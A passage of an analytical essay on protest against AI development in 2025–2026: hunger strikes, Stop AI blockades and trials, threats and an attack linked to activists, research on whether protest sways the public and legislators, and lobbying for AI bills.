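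In June 2026 the jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The district attorney's announcement doesn't mention the necessity defence, so it is unclear whether the jurors considered the danger of AI. The formal name of the last offence refers to a riot, although prosecutors described people sitting in front of a door. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety to get what they want.

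Kaufmyn was sentenced to two weeks in jail. She had faced up to a year and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. While she was serving her sentence, Democracy Now! introduced her in the broadcast *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* as probably the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI. She may be the first to serve a sentence, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail in December 2025, after allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

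The trial drew little interest. About twenty supporters, most in red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall before Kaufmyn's court appearance, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the emailed press release. The jail sentence got her onto a national programme at least sixteen months after the blockade. She spoke first about AI systems that might take control and "may kill all of us", then about surveillance, war, lost jobs and suicides. The programme's written introduction quoted only her later remarks to explain why she had protested.

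### The hunger strikes of 2025

In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could wipe out humanity, and call for an end to its development. In London Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. They asked Demis Hassabis for much less, a public commitment to the kind of conditional pause that Trazzi later demanded at his marches.

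Trazzi gave up after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. Sheremet planned to continue when a reporter from The San Francisco Standard (2025) spoke to him. Reichstadter lasted 30 days, until his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not replied. Hassabis didn't make the promise either. Four months later, at Davos, he spoke about a pause in friendlier terms, but nobody has shown that the fast led to this.

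Hunger strikers have usually had more power in prison. When the suffragette Marion Wallace Dunlop refused food in London's Holloway Prison in 1909, the authorities released her after 91 hours because they would have been responsible if she had died. They soon began force-feeding other suffragettes instead. A company has no such responsibility for a protester outside its office, who is free to go home and eat. It also has a reason to refuse even a small request. If Amodei had agreed to a meeting because somebody was starving, he would have shown others that a hunger strike could get them one too.

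The fasts may have influenced employees more than their bosses. Trazzi told Dazed that a chief executive who says everyone might die should act accordingly. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk, and one came out during the interview to ask about the protest because he thought the discussion was important. Many others walked past with their eyes on the ground. Such conversations seem unlikely in front of a chained door, and campaigners who hope for whistleblowers need employees willing to talk to them.

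### Comparison with other campaigns over AI

Campaigners have forced companies and governments to change their plans for AI, but usually over more immediate harms. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made specific demands about an AI system to those responsible for it, and sorted the results into relief for individuals, changes to a system, wider policy reform, and little or no change. The hunger strikes and Stop AI's blockades so far belong in the last category.

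One of the clearest successes cited for protest is the British exam dispute of 2020. The government had cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm lowered many of the grades teachers predicted. Students protested, and within days the government dropped the algorithm and went back to the teachers' grades.

Pi and colleagues identify several conditions that shape the outcome of a dispute, and the students had most of them. The harm was tangible, since thousands of teenagers could show the wrong grades they had received, and everybody knew who was responsible. The government also had an alternative ready, and switching to it caused little more than embarrassment. The extinction that AGI protesters warn about has not harmed anyone yet, several companies would share the blame for it, and none of them has an alternative that it likes as much as AGI.

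Google's employees had leverage that Reichstadter lacked with Anthropic, because the company needed them. When they protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let the contract lapse.

The 43 cases are not evidence of how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers picked them from 87 candidates for variety and good documentation, and a campaign that nobody noticed would never have reached their list. Their account of how institutions fight back is more useful here. Companies and authorities deny responsibility, play down the harm, defend the system, avoid scrutiny, make it harder to complain, or offer small concessions to gain time. Amodei's silence is an easy way to avoid scrutiny. OpenAI's critics could also see the order that kept Reichstadter away from its offices as a restriction on complaint, although courts routinely make such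 orders for people awaiting trial.

### Why moderates may gain from unpopular protesters

Nobody has run an experiment on how the public reacts to blockades of AI companies. Research on other movements suggests that people would like the blockaders less, but might like more moderate campaigners better.

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested the first part in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, they showed people more or less extreme versions of protests about subjects including animal rights, abortion and Donald Trump. They defined extreme protests as those that seemed harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when it used extreme methods, largely regardless of their own politics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less.

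The researchers traced this to a series of reactions. People judged the extreme action immoral, felt less sympathy with the protesters, stopped thinking of them as people like themselves, and withdrew their support. The dilemma in the title is that these actions also attract the attention a movement needs. A hunger strike causes little disruption and harms no one else, so these results are weak evidence about Reichstadter's fast, but they apply fairly directly to chaining a door.

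The second part depends on the radical flank, the sociologists' term for members of a movement with more extreme demands or methods than the rest. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another group from the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the other group was. The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical methods.

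They explain this as a contrast effect. A group that holds marches seems milder to someone who has just read about a group that destroys property. The description of the moderates was the same in every version, but participants who had read about the destructive group saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more, and so supported them more.

These findings are compatible because they concern support for different groups. As an invented example, suppose that 20 people in 100 support the blockaders and 40 support a lawful group. A blockade might put off ten of the 20 and lead five others, who used to find the lawful group extreme, to see it as reasonable. Support for the blockaders could therefore halve while support for the lawful group rose to 45. Feinberg and colleagues generally gave people only one set of protesters to judge, so anyone put off by those protesters had no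 milder group to prefer.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil repeatedly disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It tended to rise most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most.

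The rise is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who missed the protests. A United Nations climate conference in Egypt that week could also have improved people's opinion of environmental groups in general. One of the researchers, James Ozden, founded Social Change Lab, which advises movements on tactics. Still, the result matches what the experiments predict, and a backlash against all climate campaigners would have shown up as a fall.

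AI protesters can't count on the same benefit. An unknown group can't make others look moderate, and while almost everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, Stop AI struggles to get reporters to a press conference. The public must also be able to tell the groups apart, and Stop AI, PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop the AI Race are easier to confuse than Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth.

The experiments also weaken one argument for blunt slogans. Supporters of a ban say that demanding a ban makes a pause look reasonable. Simpson and colleagues varied both the radical group's demands and its methods, and only radical methods made the moderate group more popular. If that holds for AI, a more radical group would not make PauseAI more popular by holding "Don't build AGI" placards at a lawful picket, but it might by staging a blockade.

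The broadcast of Kaufmyn's interview is a good example. The next guest was Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who briefs lawmakers and had testified to Congress. He wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, a demand about as drastic as Stop AI's. But he probably seemed more moderate than Kaufmyn, because he was speaking as an invited expert, minutes after she had spoken on a crackling line from the county jail.

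### Sam Kirchner

Stop AI had rules against violence, but in November 2025 the group came to believe that Kirchner, one of its founders, no longer accepted them. Kirchner, who was 27, allegedly assaulted another leader, Matthew Hall, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. The group expelled him. His statements made members fear that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees, and they alerted the police.

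On 21 November, callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices to kill people. The company told its staff to stay inside. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quotes an internal message, first reported by Wired, that described a Stop AI activist as having "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The same day, a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner because he had missed a hearing on the trespassing charges.

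No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. He has had no chance to answer the accusations, and it remains unclear whether he ever meant to carry out a threat. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch, saying, "We're worried about you and we really care about you."

Even a hostile commentator in City Journal, the magazine of a conservative think tank, credited Stop AI with making the danger public. Doing so hurt the group's image, because reporters knew about Kirchner's threats partly through his friends' disclosures, and the story linked Stop AI's name with the word "murder" five months before the next alarm.

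### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break the glass doors and threatening to burn the building.

Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been having "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case a property crime at best, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Police arrested two more people that Sunday after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, but Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shot was related to Altman.

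Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat service. PauseAI said that he joined two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, roughly one every three weeks, and that none contained an explicit call to violence. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That message could be a hint at violence, but thousands of activists have written much the same thing to get people to come to a march.

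The server was open to anyone in the world. Elmore told Goldman that it was separate from the channels her American group uses for organising, and that Moreno-Gama had taken no further steps to join and had never held a role. Nobody has produced evidence that contradicts her. He had taken part in PauseAI's online discussions, but there is no sign that he organised anything for the group or that anyone in it knew what he was planning.

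He had also visited Stop AI's public forum months before the attack. According to the group, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have cut him off from the people best placed to notice a change in him.

Both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Elmore, who heard the news on her way to lobby Congress, said she felt "really smeared" by the connection. Stop AI added that it had removed both its founders in 2025, although Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group in 2026. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made her work more important, because non-violent organising gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

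### Whether extinction warnings share the blame

Some critics hold people who warn about extinction partly responsible. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made this argument earlier about Kirchner. After the April attack, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a documentary in which Elmore stresses how little time may be left.

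The April case gives her argument some support, since the suspect had a manifesto that warned of humanity's extinction. The idea plainly mattered to him, but it is much harder to say whether he would have attacked someone without it. If his lawyers are right about his mental health, he might have found another cause, or the warnings might have turned a private crisis into an attack on a particular man. Two cases are far too few to tell these possibilities apart.

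Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping campaigners for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring these campaigners is dangerous. In his account, the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

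Sizemore and Lubrano may be right that peaceful groups give people an outlet. City Journal warns instead about a disaffected young person in a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes". A group can easily provide an outlet and raise the moral stakes at the same time. Kirchner spent more than a year in non-violent activism, and a colleague sometimes urged him to calm down. No one can know whether the activism held him back for a year or brought him to the crisis.

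A violent reaction doesn't make a true warning false, and campaigners could hardly keep warnings about AI quiet when people in the industry have been giving them to large audiences for years. Altman, whose house was attacked, once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", so anyone who blames campaigners for the idea would have to blame him too.

Campaigners can control how they describe the danger. Someone who believes that a few identifiable people are certain to kill everyone within a year or two may conclude that anything is justified. That conclusion is wrong even if the fear is correct. Hurting one executive would leave his company running and its rivals still competing, and it would make politicians less willing to be seen with anyone who wants a pause. Campaigners can say this openly, and they can avoid presenting a 10% risk as a certainty. The events of April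 2026 make it easier to understand why PauseAI has a rule against attacking people's character.

### Violent and non-violent protest in the 1960s

The best evidence that violence can set back a cause comes from the American civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and votes, depending on whether protesters used violence.

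| What Wasow examined | Non-violent protest | Violence begun by protesters |
|---|---|---|
| News, speeches and public concern | Moved towards civil rights | Moved towards crime and disorder |
| Votes for president | Democratic share up 1.6–2.5% in nearby counties | White voters shifted 1.5–7.9% towards the Republicans in 1968 |

The Democrats were by then more closely associated with civil rights, so they gained votes from nonviolent protests and lost votes from violent ones. Wasow concluded that the violence probably decided the 1968 election for Richard Nixon, who campaigned on law and order.

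Wasow used rainfall to estimate whether riots changed votes, because places with and without riots also differed in many other ways. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer people riot in the rain. Rain in April should not otherwise affect how anyone votes in November. If white voters in dry counties moved further towards the Republicans than similar voters in wet ones, the riots are the likely reason. The method is not conclusive, because rain falls on whole regions at once, and neighbouring counties may have shared other reasons for voting as they did.

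The study may not apply well to AI protest. Wasow studied large crowds, not one man's alleged attack on a house. The crowds often gathered in neighbourhoods with long-standing grievances against the police, and race strongly influenced how white voters reacted to them. In 1968, people also got their news from a few television channels and newspapers, which could draw the whole country's attention to disorder within a week.

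A similar shift in coverage happened on a small scale in April 2026. Elmore had gone to Washington to talk about a pause, but reporters asked her about a man who had posted 34 messages on a chat server. Goldman's headline described PauseAI and Stop AI as "facing questions after the attack". It is less clear that the effect lasted, because the London marches kept growing and by September the public was paying far more attention to the warnings than to the attack.

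Wasow's results are also mixed for non-violent protesters. Peaceful civil rights protests had their strongest effects when police or white mobs attacked the marchers and news coverage showed the country who was in the wrong. The police outside OpenAI invited Stop AI to continue protesting on the pavement, and the photographs from that Saturday are unlikely to have made anyone angry on the protesters' behalf.

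## How protest reaches legislators

A member of Congress can learn something from a photograph of people sitting in front of OpenAI's doors, even if it doesn't move her. She wants to keep her seat, and she usually has only a rough idea of how many of her voters care about AI or how strongly. Polls help a little, but it takes only a second to tell a pollster that you are "somewhat concerned". Marching takes up a Saturday, so it shows her more clearly how strongly someone cares.

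### What a crowd is evidence of

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A political leader has to choose a policy, citizens each know something relevant to the choice, and protesting takes time and effort. The size of a protest can inform the leader, but much of what people know never reaches her. Some people with extreme views protest whatever they know, to push her their way. Others with extreme views stay at home and hope she decides in ignorance. Moderates who hardly mind which policy wins also stay at home, because protesting isn't worth the trouble. The only informative protesters are moderates who care enough to act and would have stayed away had they known something different. A sensible leader therefore estimates how many protesters would have come anyway, ignores them, and changes policy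 if the number left passes a threshold.

Lohmann's model suggests that a legislator learns very little when Guido Reichstadter protests over AI, because he had already protested about the climate by fasting and about abortion by spending 28 hours on a bridge. She would learn much more from a first-time marcher. This gives PauseAI UK another reason to value its many first-time campaigners, whom it already counts as a strength because they make its protests more interesting to journalists.

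Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI matters to enough of her voters to affect the next election. Then a crowd gathers outside her office. She thinks such a crowd is 60% likely if the issue matters to her voters and 20% likely if it doesn't. The probability that it matters is now

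(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43.

Now suppose that the organisers have a list of devoted supporters who come to everything. She thinks the crowd is 50% likely if the issue matters to her voters and 40% likely if it doesn't, so the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.10 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.24.

A crowd will barely change a legislator's mind if she suspects that somebody paid the protesters, because paid protesters could have turned up whether or not voters cared.

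The legislator also learns from a protest that nobody attends. If she knew about the protest in the first example and nobody came, her estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. Organisers who announce a march and then draw two dozen people may therefore leave her estimate lower than if they had announced nothing.

### What moved Belgian politicians

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested Charles Tilly's claim that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Their experiment involved 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. Legislators rarely agree to take part in experiments, but about two-thirds of those asked to join this one, in the spring of 2015, did so.

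Researchers visited the politicians in their offices and showed each of them two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a march for a faster and more humane asylum procedure. The demand was always the same, but the researchers varied whether the marchers were calm or broke shop windows, and whether they shared a single message or had several. The crowd was either about 500, "much less" than expected, or more than 5,000, much more than expected, and another march was either planned for the following week or not. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers and how willing they were to act, for instance by asking a question in parliament.

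| Change in the report | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm marchers instead of broken windows | +0.03 | +0.38* | +0.12 |
| One message instead of several | +0.28* | +0.35* | +0.35* |
| A large crowd instead of a small one | +0.35* | +0.28* | +0.44* |
| A further march planned | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant effects. All are small, and even together they raised politicians' average agreement by only about a point, from 5.3 when the march had none of the four qualities to 6.4 when it had all of them. Politicians' existing views mattered far more. A left-wing French-speaking specialist who already favoured asylum seekers would score an estimated 8.6 on agreement, and her political opposite 2.4. But the protest features seemed to affect supporters and opponents of the cause about equally, so marchers have some reason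 to address people who disagree with them.

The result on unity is a problem for AI protesters who want a broad coalition. In the reports with several messages, some marchers also called for peace in Syria, which no Belgian politician opposed, and the narrator remarked that everybody seemed to have their own reason for coming. That remark could also describe the London march of February 2026, where Maxime Fournes presented the variety as a strength. In the experiment, a single message had roughly the same effect as a crowd ten times the size. An alliance that doubles a march but blurs its demand would therefore probably make the march less effective with legislators.

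The politicians reported their intentions minutes after watching, and nobody checked whether they later acted on them. Asylum was also a long-debated issue on which most of them had firm opinions. Wouters and Walgrave expect protest to have more effect on newer issues, which would include AI. But even the "small" crowd in their study, at 500 people, was bigger than nearly every AI protest so far, and the politicians had no choice about seeing it.

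### Rain on the Tea Party

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence of what legislators do in response to protest, rather than what they say they would do. It studies the first big rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended them on 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns. The paper uses the weather much as Omar Wasow did in his study of riots. It compares counties where it rained that day with counties that stayed dry but were equally likely to have rain on a given day in April. Rain roughly halved attendance.

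In the 2010 House elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher in dry counties. Each additional protester was associated with about 12 more Republican votes, though the plausible range runs from about four to 21. Representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative pressure group scored in 2010, and Democrats in those districts were nine percentage points more likely to retire.

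Any single estimate based on weather could be partly luck. Madestam and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days, when it couldn't have affected the rallies. About 9% of those days gave an effect on the Republican vote share at least as large, in either direction. When they combined all their outcomes, only 2.9% did. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate of 12 votes.

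These results don't fit well with the idea that legislators simply treat crowd size as information about what voters think. A representative knows when it has rained in her own district, so she should treat 400 people in a downpour as equal to 800 in sunshine. Madestam and colleagues also found no sign that the gap between wet and dry districts closed over the next year, and the gap in voting records was if anything larger in 2010. If representatives had only missed the wet rallies because newspapers ignored them, the gap should have closed as letters and polls told them what their voters thought.

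They argue that the rallies changed voters. People who met at the rallies formed local groups, gave money and talked to their neighbours. The following year's rallies were about twice as large where it had stayed dry in 2009. Shortly before the 2010 election, strong support for the movement was about six percentage points higher in those districts, when the national average was only 12%.

For a group like PauseAI, the crowd a legislator sees on the day may therefore matter less than whether the people in it go home and start a local group. Counties that held a Tea Party rally had about 800 protesters each on average, close to the higher estimate for London in November 2026. But there were rallies in 542 counties on one day, eighteen months before an election, and the Republican Party welcomed the protesters' votes. AI protesters have mostly gathered in a few cities where the AI companies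 are. Irreplaceable's walkout across 50 cities and campuses in October 2026 was closer to the Tea Party's approach, but it took place two weeks before the midterm elections, which left little time for organising.

### Emails and telephone calls

Voters can also contact their legislators directly. Daniel Bergan, of Michigan State University, tested whether this works during a real campaign in New Hampshire, in which volunteers emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators in support of an upcoming bill. According to the review essay *Writing Your Representatives*, these legislators each received only about three emails, and they were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those who weren't emailed. Bergan called the effect "substantial" in his conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), and thought that telephone calls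 or visits might work even better.

Bergan later tested telephone calls in Michigan with Richard Cole. Legislators who heard from constituents were about 12 points more likely to support the bill, and 65 calls worked no better than 22. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reported that a legislator's party, gender and margin of victory made no difference. The results suggest that a legislator learns most from the first few calls, because they show her that somebody in the district is paying attention.

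Three emails can matter in New Hampshire because each legislator there represents about 3,000 people. A member of the US House represents roughly 250 times as many, and in 2013 congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that it takes about 17,000 messages to change the result of one vote in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. PauseAI US claims more than 5,000 calls and emails. By that estimate, if all of them had been about the same bill in Congress, they would have had about a 0.25% chance of changing the outcome. The estimate is based on two experiments and a lot of guesswork, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

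Software has also made messages easier to send, which makes them less informative. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey in which the number of messages made no difference to state legislators on prominent issues and counted against the senders on less prominent ones. Bayes' rule would suggest this, since a legislator who knows that a website wrote an email knows it might have arrived even if few people cared. Contacting a politician isn't rare, either. In a 2018 survey cited by the economist Lucy Page, 23% of Americans said they had done so within the past year.

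Senior congressional staff have told researchers that in-person visits influence legislators most, followed by individually written messages and then form letters. Staff have a reason to flatter constituents, but their ranking matches the theory.

### PauseAI US on Capitol Hill

In April 2026 PauseAI US brought volunteers to Washington for PauseCon, an event lasting several days that included sign-making, a lobbying workshop, meetings in congressional offices and a demonstration in front of the Capitol. This kind of contact takes a lot of effort, and some volunteers travelled from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. Felix De Simone, the group's organising director, arranged meetings for at least sixty of the volunteers.

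The volunteers' message was much more detailed than any placard. They were to ask first for the two biggest things, support for a global treaty to halt frontier AI development and a public statement about the risk of extinction. The fallback was to ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the previous September. Members of certain committees were also asked to hold a hearing. A half-persuaded legislator could therefore agree to something smaller, which isn't possible with a slogan like "Don't build AGI".

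The guest speaker, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, advised participants to say "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because in American usage a treaty needs the Senate's consent. One participant, who works for MIRI, thought this was good advice for a policy expert but unnecessary for a worried constituent, and noted that "treaty" fits on a sign. Leahy also described meeting a rude congressional aide who assumed he wanted China to win. When Leahy replied that it would obviously be stupid for America to pause alone, the aide became more interested.

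The effect of the meetings is unclear. Most were with aides, whose job includes making visitors feel heard. Veronica Escobar, a representative from Texas, had planned to attend one but was delayed by a vote and only stopped by to say hello. The MIRI employee visited only Democrats' offices, and Democrats had little influence over the committees, which Republicans controlled. Participants planned to follow up, which matters because a single conversation may do nothing. *Writing Your Representatives* mentions four field experiments in two state legislatures in which professional lobbyists met legislators once or twice and had no significant effect on their positions. Only three lobbyists took part, so a more skilled one might have had more effect.

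The demonstration attracted little attention from passers-by, who see protests at the Capitol all the time. It seems to have been more useful to the participants. The MIRI employee, who had never been to a protest before, came away more inclined to attend others. The group hoped to grow from about 30 local chapters to 75 that year. If the Tea Party's experience applies here, that growth would do more to bring about a pause than the speeches did.

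A protester who flies in from Anchorage sends a very costly signal. Her senators learn that one Alaskan cares a great deal, but not whether others do. By Lohmann's reasoning, someone that committed would have come regardless.

### PauseAI UK in Westminster

PauseAI UK has the clearest record of following a protest with parliamentary work. In June 2025 it held the mock trial outside Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety promises. In August it repeated the accusation in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by more than 60 British politicians. TIME, which first reported the letter, established that the company hadn't given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it.

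A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK mentions this right after describing the letter, without explicitly claiming credit. The group might deserve some, since bad publicity about one release gives a company a reason to behave better at the next. But the institute had its own reasons to press for access, and Google may already have intended to grant it. Correspondence between Google and the institute would settle whether the letter had an effect if it showed when they agreed and whether anyone mentioned the letter.

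Several of the MPs who signed later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where MPs can raise a subject but can't make law. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. A sympathetic critic, commenting on the group's account of its year, asked how it knew that any of this had strengthened its position. Joseph Miller replied that he believed three MPs, Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam, had used its notes. Mohamed had also tabled one of its amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The critic also asked about the documentary that the group screened in Parliament, but Miller said that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff had come.

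Mohamed's amendment is better evidence of influence than any march can provide, because anyone can compare its wording with what the group sent him. But it came from a working relationship. The marches may have helped by recruiting the volunteers who did the work, or Miller might have got the same amendment without the marches.

PauseAI UK's longer-term plans combine the two methods. One plan is to become a special interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, twenty in each constituency, who would write to their MP and then visit the MP together. (Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000.) The model is the American sugar lobby. One politician recalled of that lobby, "My phone did not stop ringing for the next five weeks." Miller told the critic that about twenty people were giving the group more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and that perhaps a hundred reliably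 came to events.

Unlike PauseAI, the sugar lobby also showed the politician who would vote against him and why. Its callers made pumps, plugs and boxes for sugar producers, and they told him that he was threatening their jobs. Mayors called about local employers.

The other plan is a mass movement. The group says its protests have doubled in size about every seven months. It imagines this growth continuing until a serious AI accident frightens the public, a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. The critic put the chance of continued growth at 50%, of a big enough accident at 10% and of a government response at 10%, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are connected, because an accident that brought a million people onto the streets would also frighten ministers. He put the chance of the accident at 30% and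 called the chance of a response after it fairly high. If "fairly high" means 50%, the combined chance rises to 7.5%.

Neither number is very reliable, but they show that the disagreement is largely about whether a government would give way. The largest British precedent is discouraging, since British troops joined the invasion of Iraq less than five weeks after the huge London march against it in February 2003.

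Growth has roughly kept to the trend so far. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, doubling every seven months would give about 730 by 21 November, and reported attendance at that day's march ranged from hundreds to about 1,000. But growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the same rate, and many of the marchers expect superintelligence well before then.

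### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI does a lot of lobbying and little street protest. Its staff ask lawmakers for a private meeting, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and invite them to support a public statement. They had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers by May 2025, and by the end of that year more than 100 members of Britain's parliaments had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

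That is more politicians than signed PauseAI UK's letter, and it shows that campaigners can collect politicians' names without a large march. It is weaker evidence that marches are useless, because the campaigns differed in other ways. PauseAI UK's letter accused a particular company of breaking its word, which some politicians would hesitate to sign whatever they thought about extinction. ControlAI also had the money for polls, billboards and sponsored videos, while PauseAI UK's entire budget was about £100,000 a year. ControlAI involves constituents too, through a website that helps people send their representatives either a form letter or one of their own, usually about extinction risk in general and without naming a bill.

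Signing a statement commits a politician to very little in either case. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their own party. Both groups have met politicians. Using up goodwill with party colleagues to promote an AI bill is much harder for an MP, and so far there are few examples.

Leahy's presence at PauseCon suggests that the two approaches are less separate than the groups' names imply. An aide who has met a frightened constituent may be more willing to hear from an expert the following week, and more likely to remember what the expert said.

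### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House had passed a version that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. State laws made up most of the regulation that American AI companies faced, and there was no federal law to replace them. The vote was a major success for anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

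PauseAI US had asked its newsletter readers to contact Congress about the moratorium. Groups worried about extinction do not seem to have held a large street protest before the vote. PauseAI's biggest protest that June was in London and was about a different issue.

Many people with more power wanted the same outcome. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress, as had 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors, who disliked Washington taking away their powers. Child safety groups and unions objected too, as did Nashville musicians, who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against imitating their voices. Even Dario Amodei had argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was too long.

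The contest effectively ended the day before the vote, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise she had negotiated with Ted Cruz, the senator who had led the effort for the moratorium. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, almost nobody had a reason to be seen defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The lopsided result therefore doesn't show that public pressure was irresistible.

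To find out whether protesters or their emails mattered, one would therefore look at Blackburn and a handful of other undecided Republicans in the last days of June. Senate offices keep records of calls and messages. If her office had heard from hundreds of worried Tennesseans that weekend, and they had learned about the moratorium from PauseAI, the group could fairly claim a small share of the credit. Her public explanation, however, was that the compromise would let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives, and she didn't mention extinction.

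The success was also incomplete. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The bills of December 2026

Stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one, and by December 2026 campaigners wanted some bills passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

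- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

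None of them is law, but a power to limit the growth of capabilities is much closer to what PauseAI wants than anything Congress was considering in 2023, when two people protested outside DeepMind.

In the preceding months, PauseAI US had lobbied on Capitol Hill, students had occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August, and participants in Irreplaceable's October walkout had called for federal regulation and a freeze. But those months also included the Hugging Face attack, the petition from AI companies' employees, Jacob Coxon's resignation and polls in which most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Any of these could have persuaded a legislator to draft a bill, and they came so close together that the order of events is very weak evidence of which one did.

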